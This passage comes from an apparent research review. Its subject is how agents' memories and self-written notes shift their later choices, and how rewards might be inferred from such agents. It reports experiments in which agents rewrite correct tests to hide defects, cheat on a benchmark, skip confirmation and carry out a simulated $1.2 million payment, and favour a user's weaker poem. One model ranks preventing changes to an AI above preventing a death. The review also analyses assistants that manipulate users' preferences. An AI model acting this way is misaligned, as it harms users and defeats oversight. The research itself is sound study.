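The commentary *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* rejects this conclusion, arguing that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can have extreme and unintuitive effects on a model's answers. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues deny having claimed that the model is sentient and present new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence. The objection still applies to the original design, because the offer of a choice stays in the context while the model rates Putin and could affect the ratings directly, without any sense of having chosen.

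GPT-4o may also have recognised the experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) describes some classic psychological effects that appear in language models only when the prompt names the experimental paradigm. In those cases, the model may be producing behaviour it has learnt to associate with human subjects. A single sentence giving the model a persona could remove, weaken or reverse an effect, depending on the effect. The prompts that Lehr and colleagues describe do not name the paradigm, but their instruction is common in the literature on dissonance.

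In both main studies, the model's own output changed its later ratings. Neither study shows whether it matters that the model wrote the essay itself, because no group of runs supplied an essay by someone else. In other settings, supplied text can be enough to change a model's choices. In *Who Has The Final Say?* (2025), GPT changed its choice between two options to match a single partner's about 40 per cent of the time, and almost always did so when it faced a larger group that disagreed.

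The Putin ratings show a change in expressed attitude, which is closer to a changed preference than an arithmetic error is. But the model gave them immediately after writing, in the same context, so they don't show a stable pattern that would carry over to other tasks or last through a longer conversation.

### Notes that outlast the task

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, tested whether notes from harmless work change what an agent does in later sessions, using five Claude models and GPT-5.6. Each model worked through a short scripted session and wrote a note for future use. The researchers then opened a new session with that note, a raw transcript of the first session, or no memory.

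In one experiment, the first session was a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother. One note by Claude Sonnet 4.6 recorded that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In the later session, a user asked for a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Without the note, the agent queried the payment in all ten runs. With it, the agent applied the configuration in all ten. (The payment, like the other high-stakes tasks, was simulated.)

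Another experiment first gave the agent out-of-date tests for a program that was correct and locked, so the right repair was to update the tests. After ten such repairs, the agent was given a correct test that failed because the locked program had a defect. In one case, the program gave administrator rights to users with an unknown role. The agent should have left the test alone and reported the defect, but it could instead hide the defect by rewriting the test to accept it.

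The table shows how often each Claude model took an unsafe action in 100 everyday scenarios and how often it masked a defect.

| Model | Unsafe action: no memory / transcript / note | Masked defect: no memory / transcript / note |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0% / 34% / 79% | 11% / 45% / 78% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% / 14% / 39% | 3% / 1% / 82% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1% / 23% / 58% | 12% / 9% / 77% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% / 17% / 16% | 5% / 1% / 41% |
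| Fable 5 | 1% / 3% / 5% | 0% / 0% / 5% |

GPT-5.6 masked 36 per cent of defects without memory and 96 per cent with notes.

Comparing transcripts with notes helps show what the model's own writing contributed. Sonnet 5 masked almost no defects after receiving the full record of its repairs, but 82 per cent after receiving its own summary. In the chore experiment, most models' notes also had a larger effect than the transcripts, though Opus 4.8 showed no real difference. Notes are shorter than transcripts and look more like instructions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of losing detail from the effect of changing the format.

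Some of the effect came from what the models wrote. A judge model compared 599 notes with the user's original words, on a five-level scale from permission for one action to general permission for irreversible actions affecting others. It rated 93 per cent of the notes as broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average. Narrower notes were only slightly safer. Those at the middle level or below led to unsafe actions in 79 per cent of episodes, compared with 86 per cent for the broadest notes, so an agent can extend a rule when acting on a note as well as when writing one.

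In the chore experiment, the process began with the user's request and continued through the model's note. The simplest reading is that the model obeyed the note. An agent that always wanted to please its user would also skip confirmation if it believed that the user wanted this everywhere. Its aim would not have changed, but it would be mistaken about what the user wanted. The same reading fits a variant in which the user asked the agent to prioritise speed on one chore. Each Claude model turned this request into a lasting goal in between 77 and 99 per cent of its notes, and Sonnet 4.6 then took unsafe actions in more than half of the confirmation tasks.

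The test repairs are a better example of an agent changing its own later behavior, because nobody told the agent to update tests. It worked out the procedure, wrote it down and later followed it. In one episode, Opus 4.7 remarked on the defect in the permission check but still rewrote the test to accept it. But a note such as "when a test disagrees, update the test" is still an instruction, even if the agent wrote it.

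An experiment with poems produced the clearest shift in a choice between options. Users described a painful event, asked for kindness and mentioned a hobby in which criticism hurt them. In a later session, the agent had to pick the better of two poems, one of which was labelled in the prompt as the user's. When the user's poem was the weaker one, notes from the earlier conversations raised the rate at which Sonnet 4.6 picked it from 21 to 55 per cent. Notes from users who had suffered because of careless praise had the opposite effect, raising the share of sound arguments in which Opus 4.7 asserted flaws from about 1 per cent to about 60 per cent.

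These notes changed the agent's pattern of choices in tasks that the earlier conversation had not mentioned, which meets part of the definition of a changed preference. However, the agent answered the poem question with a single letter, so we can't tell whether the note changed which poem it ranked higher or only which answer it thought the user would like.

Liang and colleagues designed the later tasks to fall outside the notes' proper scope, so the rates don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Newer models were not consistently safer. On a coding benchmark whose tests contradict the specification, notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29 to 74 per cent, but raised Sonnet 4.6's by only 4 percentage points and barely changed Fable 5's.

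### Memories that someone else supplied

Similar changes occur when the agent has no part in writing its memory. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models 105 professional tasks that required setting the options of a software tool. The models did each task with no memories, with neutral memories about the user's private life, and with memories that showed a trait such as impatience or thrift. In one example, the model had to merge a large product catalogue for a user who liked to skim novels. The study tested whether the model would choose a quick check of the data over a thorough one.

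With neutral memories, between 5 and 12 per cent of important settings moved from their no-memory value to a worse one, depending on the model. With the biased memories, between 38 and 83 per cent did. Neutral memories also add text, so extra text alone accounts for little of the change.

These figures are close to the worst case. The researchers had a model revise each scenario up to four times to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2, and the memories often shared words with the tool's settings. When they gave each task a biased memory from a different scenario, which had no such shared words, the excess over neutral memories fell from 43 to 18 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and from 74 to 63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

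These effects all came from text supplied to the models, so they don't show whether agents change themselves, but they do help explain how memories work. In Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose internal activity the researchers could inspect, memories of a trait pushed that activity in the same direction as explicit instructions to act on the trait. The models seem to have treated a description of the user's private habits much like an order. Software for managing memory can make this worse. Three widely used memory systems often removed the personal context when storing a preference, leaving the model with a general rule.

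### Restoring the original prompt

If memory can preserve a change, correcting the agent's instructions may not be enough to undo it. Tallam tested this with GPT-4.1 mini by editing a description of how the agent should behave, so that it required brief, decisive answers instead of careful ones that acknowledged uncertainty. Under the edited description, the agent went through a series of interactions in which users rewarded speed and confidence, and it decided which interactions to store. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memory.

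A second model scored how strongly the decisive style showed in the answers to five workplace problems, such as how to handle a suspicious payment.

| Description | Memory | Decisive style |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edited | Kept | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Kept | 5.4 |

Restoring the description removed only 1.6 of the 5 points the edit had added, leaving 68 per cent of the change. The experiment covered only five tasks and one model family, so it demonstrates the effect but does not reliably estimate its size.

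It also leaves the cause unclear. The memory contained evidence that users liked quick, confident answers, and Tallam did not test an agent that had gathered such memories under the original description. That agent might also have scored 5.4, which would mean the edit had no lasting effect. The result is consistent with an agent that follows its users' recorded wishes, some of which it chose to store.

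A second pilot used ten tasks and two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. This time, Tallam supplied the memory, a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks. Tallam measured how far each answer was in meaning from the answer given with the original description and no memory. After the original description was restored, the distance was still about four-fifths of what it had been with the edited description.

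Tallam warns that this apparently strong persistence may reflect a general sensitivity to context, which the pilot cannot separate from the lasting effect of a memory. Adding 50 unrelated questions may change a model's answers regardless of what happened before. The measure also doesn't show whether the answers moved in the direction of the edit. The memory was the same fixed text throughout and contained no trace of the edited description, so it could not have recorded any preference that the description produced.

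### Which parts of the loop have experiments shown?

In a closed loop, the agent's output changes its memory, the memory changes its choices, and those choices shape what it stores next. Liang and colleagues demonstrate the first two steps together. Their agents turned single requests and repairs into standing rules, which then changed their behaviour in new sessions. Dabas and colleagues provide controlled evidence that memory affects choice, but their agents did not write the memories.

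There is much less evidence on repeated rounds. In the test-repair experiment, each agent kept and revised its own note for up to 15 sessions, so earlier versions could influence later ones. The table shows how often agents masked defects when using notes from different stages.

| Model | After 1 session | After 5 | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 79% | 78% | 99% |
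| Sonnet 5 | 54% | 81% | 82% | 80% |
| Opus 4.7 | 11% | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7% | 8% | 41% | 18% |
| Fable 5 | 3% | 6% | 5% | 8% |

The rate for Sonnet 5 appears stable from the fifth session onwards, but the rate for Sonnet 4.6 was still changing after the tenth, and the rate for Opus 4.8 rose and then fell. Each figure comes from only six notes, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Even a constant rate would not prove that the notes had stopped changing.

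A more basic limitation is that the agents' preferences had little opportunity to change. In every repair session, the program was locked and the test was out of date, so updating the test was always the right response. When the agents later met real defects, they could no longer write to memory, so their decisions to mask those defects were never recorded in a later note. The paraphrasing experiment described earlier did feed a model's output back to it for many rounds, but the cycles it found were in wording rather than preferences.

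None of these experiments therefore shows an agent's preferences reaching a steady state through its own choices. A direct test for the software agent in the first section would be to start several copies with notes that favour different libraries, then let each copy choose freely and revise its notes over many projects. The projects would have to suit either library equally well, and users could not say which they preferred. If the copies still favoured different libraries after their notes had stopped changing, they would have reached different steady states.

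## How should rewards be inferred from an agent that reads its own outputs?

Suppose that copies of the software agent, given notes favouring different testing libraries, settled on different ones. An observer inferring a reward function from their choices would first have to decide whether it should describe the language model, which is the same in every copy, or the model together with its notes, which differ between copies.

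### Three ways to define the agent

The narrowest definition of the agent is the fixed model in a given context. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision process of this kind, where each new piece of text is an action and only the reward is unknown. An observer who fits a reward for one context learns what the model favours there, and may need a different reward for another context. A single reward for all contexts would be defined over unrestricted histories, and such a reward can fit any behaviour.

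*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) states its conditions for one fixed prompt and one menu of answers. If the answers are A and B, a model with complete preferences should give no probability to anything else, and an option's value should not depend on its label. The paper treats these conditions as things to test, because nothing about how language models work guarantees them.

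A broader definition takes the closed loop as the agent. It includes the model, its memory and the software that updates the memory. Tallam writes the loop as

x_(t+1) = M(x_t, u_t, e_t, a_t)

where x is the agent's whole state, u the task, e the feedback from its surroundings and a its action. A reward for the loop describes what the agent does in the long run. Because M includes the memory software and depends on feedback, a company could change this reward by deleting old notes sooner or by serving different users, without altering the model.

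An observer can also treat each action as a pair that includes writing to memory, such as choosing a library and recording the choice. The reward then has to explain the notes as well as the choices, so the observer must decide whether the agent foresees how its notes will affect it later.

### An agent that remembers its choices

A small model, which is only an illustration, shows how far apart these definitions can be. An agent repeatedly chooses between A and B, and its memory keeps every choice. Let m be A's share of the remembered choices minus B's share. Three A's and one B give m = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and an empty memory counts as m = 0. The agent chooses according to

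ln[P(A) / P(B)] = θ + κm

Here θ is the agent's leaning when its memory is empty, and κ is how strongly past choices pull on the next one. If the memory kept only the latest choice, κ would be the same as the pull of repetition described in an earlier section.

With n choices in memory, the next one moves m a fraction 1/(n + 1) of the way towards 1 if it is A, or towards −1 if it is B. These steps shrink as the memory grows. The agent settles when it chooses A as often as its memory says it has, which requires

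m = tanh[(θ + κm) / 2]

because the right-hand side equals P(A) − P(B) under the noisy-choice formula.

An agent with θ = 0.2 and κ = 1 chooses A 55 per cent of the time at first. Its memory tilts towards A, which makes A more likely, until the memory settles at m ≈ 0.195 and the agent chooses A about 60 per cent of the time. An observer who ignores the memory infers a difference in reward of 0.395, about twice θ. More data would only make the observer more confident in this estimate, with a standard error of about 0.02 after 10,000 choices made once the memory has settled.

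An agent with θ = 0 and κ = 3 has no underlying leaning, but its steady state at m = 0 is unstable. When m is small, the agent's next choices favour A by about 1.5m on average, so any early imbalance tends to grow. One run settles at about 93 per cent A and another at about 93 per cent B. The inferred log-odds are +2.58 in the first and −2.58 in the second, although the same agent produced both.

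For the fixed model in a given context, the reward difference is 0.2 + m for the agent with θ = 0.2 and 3m for the agent with θ = 0. For the closed loop, the reward difference is 0.395 for the agent with θ = 0.2. The agent with θ = 0 has no single closed-loop reward, because the fitted value depends on the chance outcomes of its first few choices.

An observer cannot separate θ from κ using settled choices alone. At m = 0.195, the observer learns only that θ + 0.195κ = 0.395, which many pairs of values satisfy. Because the agent stays there, the observer can also rule out values of κ above 2/(1 − m²), or about 2.08, since small departures would then grow and the agent would leave. So if past choices attract the agent rather than repel it, θ lies between about −0.01 and 0.395.

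The same reasoning lets us infer much less about an agent that chooses A 93 per cent of the time. An agent with θ = −1 and κ = 4.17 could also stay at that rate, even though it would choose A only 27 per cent of the time with an empty memory. It can therefore be impossible to tell from settled behaviour even whether the agent's underlying leaning is towards A or away from it.

### Two edited memories

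An observer who can edit the memory can separate θ from κ. The log-odds are θ when the memory is empty and θ + κ when it contains only A's. The table compares three agents that can all settle at 60 per cent A.

| Agent | Settled | Empty memory | Only A's in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.395, κ = 0 | 60% A | 60% A | 60% A |
| θ = 0.2, κ = 1 | 60% A | 55% A | 77% A |
| θ = 0, κ = 2.03 | 60% A | 50% A | 88% A |

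For the agent in the middle row, 1,000 trials with each memory would give standard errors of about 0.06 for θ and 0.10 for κ, which are small enough to distinguish a leaning of 0.2 from one of 0.395.

This works only if each trial starts from the edited memory. If the observer cleared the memory once and then let the agent make 1,000 choices in a row, the memory would fill up again and the average would drift back towards the settled value.

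### A protocol for real agents

A real agent's memory is text rather than a single number, so an observer needs more than two edits. The simplest way to start is to run many fresh copies with empty memories and estimate θ from their first choices. Every copy is the same model reading the same input, so the observer avoids Heckman's problem of lasting differences between people.

Next, the observer should vary both the length and the balance of the record in memory. In the illustration, four A's and forty A's both give m = 1, but a real model may respond more strongly to forty. A record with equal numbers of A's and B's is a useful check, because the formula predicts the same choices as for an empty memory.

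Hand-edited memories may be unlike those the model writes itself, so the observer can instead randomise the agent's early choices. A coin flip decides each of the first ten, the agent writes its usual notes about them, and it chooses freely from the eleventh onwards. A later difference between copies assigned mostly A and copies assigned mostly B is then due to the assigned choices. Alternatively, the observer can swap notes between copies, so that each copy reads notes written by the same model.

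The observer should then let many copies run freely from different starts. If they reach different steady states, their choices there may be enough to infer θ and κ. For example, log-odds of 2.58 at m = 0.86 and −2.58 at m = −0.86 imply θ = 0 and κ = 3, if the formula is right. If every copy reaches the same steady state, as with θ = 0.2 and κ = 1, the steady states add nothing and the observer has to rely on the edited and randomised memories.

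The observer must also estimate the update rule, by comparing the agent's memory before and after each session. Suppose an agent with θ = 0 and κ = 1 records 80 per cent of its A choices but only 40 per cent of its B choices. It settles into choosing A about 63 per cent of the time, but an observer who knew θ and κ exactly and assumed a complete record would have predicted 50 per cent.

If writing to memory is an action, we also need to explain why the agent is more likely to make a record after an A (log-odds 1.39) than after a B (log-odds −0.41). The agent may want to choose A in future and foresee that these records will lead it to do so. It may also be following an instruction that happens to favour notes about A.

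The observer could announce that the memory will be deleted after this session. If the gap in recording disappears, the agent was probably writing for the sake of later sessions. The test would not show whose purposes the notes served, because an agent that kept notes only to help its user would also have no reason to continue.

Finally, the observer tests the estimates by predicting what the agent will do with a memory that was not used to make them. For θ = 0.2 and κ = 1, a record that is one-quarter A and three-quarters B should give log-odds of −0.3, or 43 per cent A. The estimates should also predict where a freely running copy of the agent will settle. If they pass the first test but fail the second, the likely sources of error are the estimated update rule and the formula when applied to memories the observer did not try.

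### Costs and failures

The protocol requires access to the agent's memory and a large number of runs. Testing one pair of options with six memories and 1,000 trials per memory takes 6,000 runs. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected 122,500 choices per model to compare 50 outcomes in five contexts, with 20 choices per pair in each context. Their trials ended after brief reasoning and an answer, whereas a trial in which an agent maintains software could take far longer.

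The edited memories may also be unlike any the agent would write. With θ = 0.2 and κ = 1, the chance that an agent's first 100 choices are all A is less than one in 300 billion. A real model given such a record might treat it as an instruction or a test, and its response would then be weak evidence of how it responds to ordinary records.

Testing the agent only with an empty memory and a memory full of A's also doesn't show how it chooses with memories in between. Suppose the first few extra A's have most of the effect, so that the log-odds are 0.2 + tanh(3m) instead of 0.2 + m. The agent's choices are the same with an empty memory and almost the same with a memory full of A's, but it settles at about 75 per cent A rather than 60. An observer who assumes the linear formula can catch the error by testing memories close to those the agent reaches.

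Clearing an agent's memory also removes any facts in its notes, so the agent may choose differently only because it has lost the record of which library its project uses.

An empty context is not neutral either. Trhlik and colleagues asked five models to compare countries, either with a bare question or as part of a task such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. With the bare question, all five models favoured countries in the Global North more than they did on average across the contexts. So θ is the agent's leaning in one context, the empty one, and its leanings in other contexts are not necessarily distortions of θ.

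### Recovering the reward used in training

Most studies that infer rewards from language models start each trial from scratch, which is the right choice for some purposes. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested whether an observer could recover the reward that researchers had used to train a model. They trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They paired outputs from each trained model with more toxic outputs from the original model, and fitted a reward function that scored the trained model's outputs higher.

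The inferred rewards classified sentences as toxic or harmless with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger one. But several reward functions did about equally well while differing in how much they penalised toxic text and rewarded harmless text.

The researchers also retrained the original models with the inferred rewards. On one benchmark, the smaller model's probability of producing toxic text fell from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent under the true reward. The larger model is a weaker test, because even the true reward lowered its probability only from 23.7 to 22.2 per cent.

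The model reads its own outputs only within a single answer. Nothing carries over to the next prompt, so the study cannot show how those outputs would affect the model's later behaviour.

Because many rewards can fit the data equally well, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) inferred a probability distribution over rewards in *The Alignment Auditor*. They narrowed it over five rounds of data, starting each round from the previous round's result. They treated each exchange as a single step from prompt to answer, and their reward depended only on the answer.

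The log-determinant of the distribution's covariance measures how much uncertainty remains, and it falls as the range of plausible rewards shrinks. It was −196 with a single round of inference and −897 with the sequential method, although accuracy was similar. If both methods used the same data, exact Bayesian updating would have given the same distribution for both, so the difference would have to come from the approximation.

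Training models on the inferred rewards gives a better reason to trust the later rounds. Models trained on the first round's reward wrote repetitive, broken-off text that avoided toxic words but made no sense. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did.

For a self-changing agent, a narrow distribution can be misleading. This kind of inference would converge on 0.395 if applied to the settled choices of the agent with θ = 0.2, because its model of behaviour does not include memory.

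Bou and colleagues' warning system might not reveal the mistake. It flags answers for which the inferred reward is uncertain, and this uncertainty had a correlation of 0.989 with the answer's distance from the training data. Such a correlation is likely when the reward is a weighted sum of the answer's features, because unusual features magnify any uncertainty about their weights. But if a changed memory led the agent to give one familiar answer more often than another, neither answer would look unusual.

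### Utilities fitted to separate choices

Other researchers have studied preferences that nobody deliberately trained. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty. They assumed that each outcome's utility varies from one question to the next around a mean μ with variance σ², so that

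P(x over y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Larger models fitted this formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, and in open-ended questions these models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues sampled each choice independently, so every choice had m = 0 in the terms of the illustration. Their method can therefore measure θ but not κ. They also checked whether utilities drifted when the question came after long records of software work, and found little change, but those records were unrelated to the outcomes. Asking the question after a record of the model's own earlier choices between the same outcomes would be a much more relevant test.

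They also asked models about futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models tended more strongly to rank these futures lower when the reversal was more severe. An agent that acted on this ranking might write notes to protect its present preferences. However, the experiment covered only hypothetical outcomes, and the models had no memory to write to.

In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models had to start work on whichever task they chose. They tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative. Almost all of them preferred questions designed to elicit what models write when free to choose a subject.

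Many models also favoured an option because of its position on the page. Wang and colleagues added a position term to the log-odds and randomised the order of the options, which let them separate position from preference. Randomising the memory would separate κ from θ in the same way. But their trials do not carry over past choices, so they cannot show whether a model that has just sorted 160 words becomes less willing to do it again.

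Trhlik and colleagues varied the context, using Mazeika and colleagues' method with 50 of the outcomes. The overall rankings stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also changed, and for the median pair the largest rate across contexts was 2.47 times the smallest.

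In one case, when writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for none of them when given only the question. The researchers could not tell whether the context changed the model's preferences or its idea of what the user expected.

The researchers supplied these contexts, so the study measures how context affects choice but not how choices change the context. The model read its own outputs only within a trial, where it wrote up to 768 tokens of reasoning before answering. Results were qualitatively similar when the researchers asked for an immediate answer, so this reasoning does not seem to explain the effect of context.

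Even in a fixed context, a utility that predicts choices may not predict other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities that predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices across seven models. They then asked the same models for essays, translations and other texts, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the model's high-utility outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

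The models could write better, since judges preferred their work 77 per cent of the time when the prompt urged them to make an effort. The models may simply not have believed in the sponsor, but the finding still matters for the protocol. Predicting the same kind of choice with a new memory is an easier test than predicting what the agent will do in a different kind of task.

### Studies that let choices feed back

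*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) comes closest to estimating θ and κ together. In the study, language models played three repeated games in which each player's interests conflict with the group's, such as sharing a limited resource. The situation in each round includes the relevant history and, where needed, the model's previous action, so earlier choices can influence later ones.

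They fitted a utility function over the model's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. At the same time, they estimated how the model turns this utility into actions. The parameters for this include a discount factor and the probability that the model looks only one step ahead. Others allow for imprecise choices, occasional choices unrelated to value, and a tendency to repeat the previous action.

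The combined model predicted held-out choices better than versions that assumed perfect planning or left out some of these parameters. A model fitted to one game also helped predict behaviour in the others. Preferences measured with 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently help, which suggests that isolated choices are a poor guide to behaviour in repeated interactions.

The repetition parameter plays much the same role as κ, but the histories in these games were not random. A model that prefers to contribute to the group will usually have contributed in the previous round too. The method relies on its assumptions about utility, planning and the other players to separate this preference from repetition. It also assumes that utility stays fixed, so if contributing made a model value the group more, the fit could attribute the change to repetition.

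Researchers could test the estimate by replacing some of a model's earlier moves with random ones and continuing the game from the altered history. They would have to keep the other players' moves and the payoffs consistent with the random moves, or the model might respond to the inconsistency. If the fitted parameters still predicted the next move, that would be much stronger evidence that they describe how the model responds to its own past.

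## Which of the agent's preferences should the inferred reward represent?

An observer who knows how much the agent values each option in each preference state, and how each choice changes that state, can predict what the agent will do. To help the agent, the observer must also decide which state's preferences to act on, because the agent may prefer different outcomes in different states.

Suppose someone starts using a short-video service, and watching makes them want to watch more. Each evening they can watch nothing, half an hour or three hours, and they don't foresee how watching will change their preferences. The table gives illustrative values for each option, depending on how much they watched the evening before.

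| Used to | No videos | Half an hour | Three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No videos | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Half an hour | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Three hours | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The person starts out used to watching no videos and chooses to watch half an hour. The next evening they choose three hours, and they keep choosing three hours after that. By then, watching half an hour is worse for them than watching none, because it only reminds them of what they are missing.

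| Preferences | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Initial | Half an hour, none, three hours |
| Present, on the second evening | Three hours, half an hour, none |
| Steady-state | Three hours, none, half an hour |
| Foreseen, with each option judged in the state it produces | None, half an hour, three hours |

All four rankings are accurate, so more data would not show which one to use. An observer could infer the first three from choices made in the relevant state, but not the fourth.

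### Deferring to present preferences

The simplest rule is to give people what they want now. It requires no comparison between states, and nobody overrules the person. Here it means offering half an hour on the first evening and three hours on every later one.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a case that is awkward for the rule of always deferring to present preferences. For health reasons, Alice tells an AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. If the assistant follows the rule, her first instruction has no effect in the situation she gave it for.

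A defender can reply that the alternative is to overrule an adult who has said what she wants. That is a good reason not to interfere uninvited. But Alice asked the assistant to refuse her, much as the phone users in the earlier experiment set limits on their own screen time.

### Judging each option in the state it produces

Dalton and Ghosal take the foreseen ranking as the standard, and call it a mistake when someone settles on an outcome ranked below another available outcome. The best outcome for the video watcher is no videos, even if they are already used to three hours. Their first evening without videos is worth −1 instead of 1, but each later one is worth 3 instead of 1, so they are ahead by the third evening.

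As with the coffee drinker, this verdict depends on how the states compare, which the person's choices do not reveal. Von Weizsäcker holds that such comparisons have no economic meaning.

However, some of the evidence that Dalton and Ghosal cite suggests that people do make them. In one set of American figures, 70 per cent of smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41 per cent had tried and failed in the previous year, stopping for at least a day. A smoker who wants to quit seems to be judging that life as a non-smoker would be better. But the observer has to ask for such reports, and they only rank the two lives, without showing how much better one is than the other.

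### Accepting changes the person approves step by step

Von Weizsäcker's standard counts a change as progress if an improving path leads to it, meaning that the person approves each step by their preferences at the time. This avoids comparing satisfaction across states. He adds an axiom that people prefer an improving path to staying where they are, even if they know their tastes will adapt along the way.

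The video watcher approves of going from no videos to half an hour, then from half an hour to three hours, and never wants to go back. Three hours is therefore the best outcome by this standard, although it is the worst by Dalton and Ghosal's.

Someone used to no videos would have refused to go straight to three hours, because they value three hours at 1 and none at 3. They accept three hours only because half an hour came first, and a company that knew this could offer the half hour to lead them there. Von Weizsäcker's argument suggests that people can't be expected to approve every outcome in advance, since they may be unable to predict their preferences five or ten years ahead. This is a reasonable defence of gradual change in general, but it is much less convincing when a company has watched thousands of earlier users go from half an hour to three and can foresee a change that the person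 can't.

Von Weizsäcker also accepts that his standard can fail for people who value things less once they have them. He calls such preferences anti-adaptive. The clothes buyer who kept switching between two combinations of purchases is an example.

### When an assistant can change the preferences it serves

So far the person's own choices have changed their preferences. Carroll and colleagues study an AI assistant whose actions can change them too. They extend the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice, to what they call a Dynamic Reward MDP. It has five parts:

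- a set S of situations;
- a set Θ of "cognitive states" the person could be in, which include beliefs and emotions as well as preferences;
- a set A of actions the assistant can take;
- a rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of each next situation and cognitive state;
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each cognitive state θ.

The cognitive state θ corresponds to h, but here the assistant takes the actions. Each R_θ can also score steps that occur while the person is in a different state. For example, someone can object now to a future in which they are happily manipulated. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have.

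Making θ part of the situation, as with the history-dependent rewards discussed earlier, does not settle which preferences the reward should represent. An assistant that then maximises the total reward judges each step by the person's preferences at that step, which is one possible standard and needs to be justified.

In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his ordinary state, Bob assigns a reward of −100 to seeing them and 10 to being left alone. Once he believes them, he assigns 100 to seeing more and −100 to being left alone. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 20 and showing him the theories earns −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30 and showing him the theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

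An assistant trained to maximise Bob's reward at each moment has an unintended incentive to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because training reinforces behaviour that gets higher rewards and Bob gives higher rewards after he has changed. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over a long period have a similar incentive, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a class of simple cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change, influence is always optimal over a long enough period if it raises the best achievable average reward.

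Planning over a shorter period does not reliably solve the problem. Clickbait yields a higher immediate reward but loses the user's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards that such an assistant could maximise. The table shows what the assistant would do under each standard for Bob, starting in his ordinary state, and for Derek, whose case is adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate being one if the assistant pushes him into it.

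| Notion | How it judges the assistant | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each step | Shows the theories | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | By their preferences at the end | Shows the theories | Pushes him |
| Initial reward | By their preferences at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences they would have had without the assistant | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
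| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time, but the assistant must not change how preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | By present preferences, one step at a time | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Must be at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

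ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, also requires that no other acceptable policy be better under some preferences and worse under none. Apart from privileged reward, which leaves the hard choice to the designer, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD protect both men, both by having the assistant do nothing. Initial reward also protects Bob, but only because he doesn't believe the theories at the start. If he did, it would keep him believing them.

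Existing training methods resemble some of these notions. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people judge answers after reading them. A chatbot trained this way can earn better judgements by flattering readers or hiding information from them.

The examples are small and use numbers the researchers chose, so they prove that each notion can fail but don't show how often it would. They also assume that the assistant knows everyone's reward functions and how those functions change. Real assistants would have to learn both, which makes the problem harder.

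ParetoUD would not allow an assistant to block the video service, because someone used to three hours prefers three hours to none. The preferences that the habit created can therefore rule out any attempt to end it. Carroll and colleagues reply that if no action is unambiguously good, it may be worth asking whether to build the system at all. That is sensible advice for the company behind the service, but it doesn't help a person who already has the habit.

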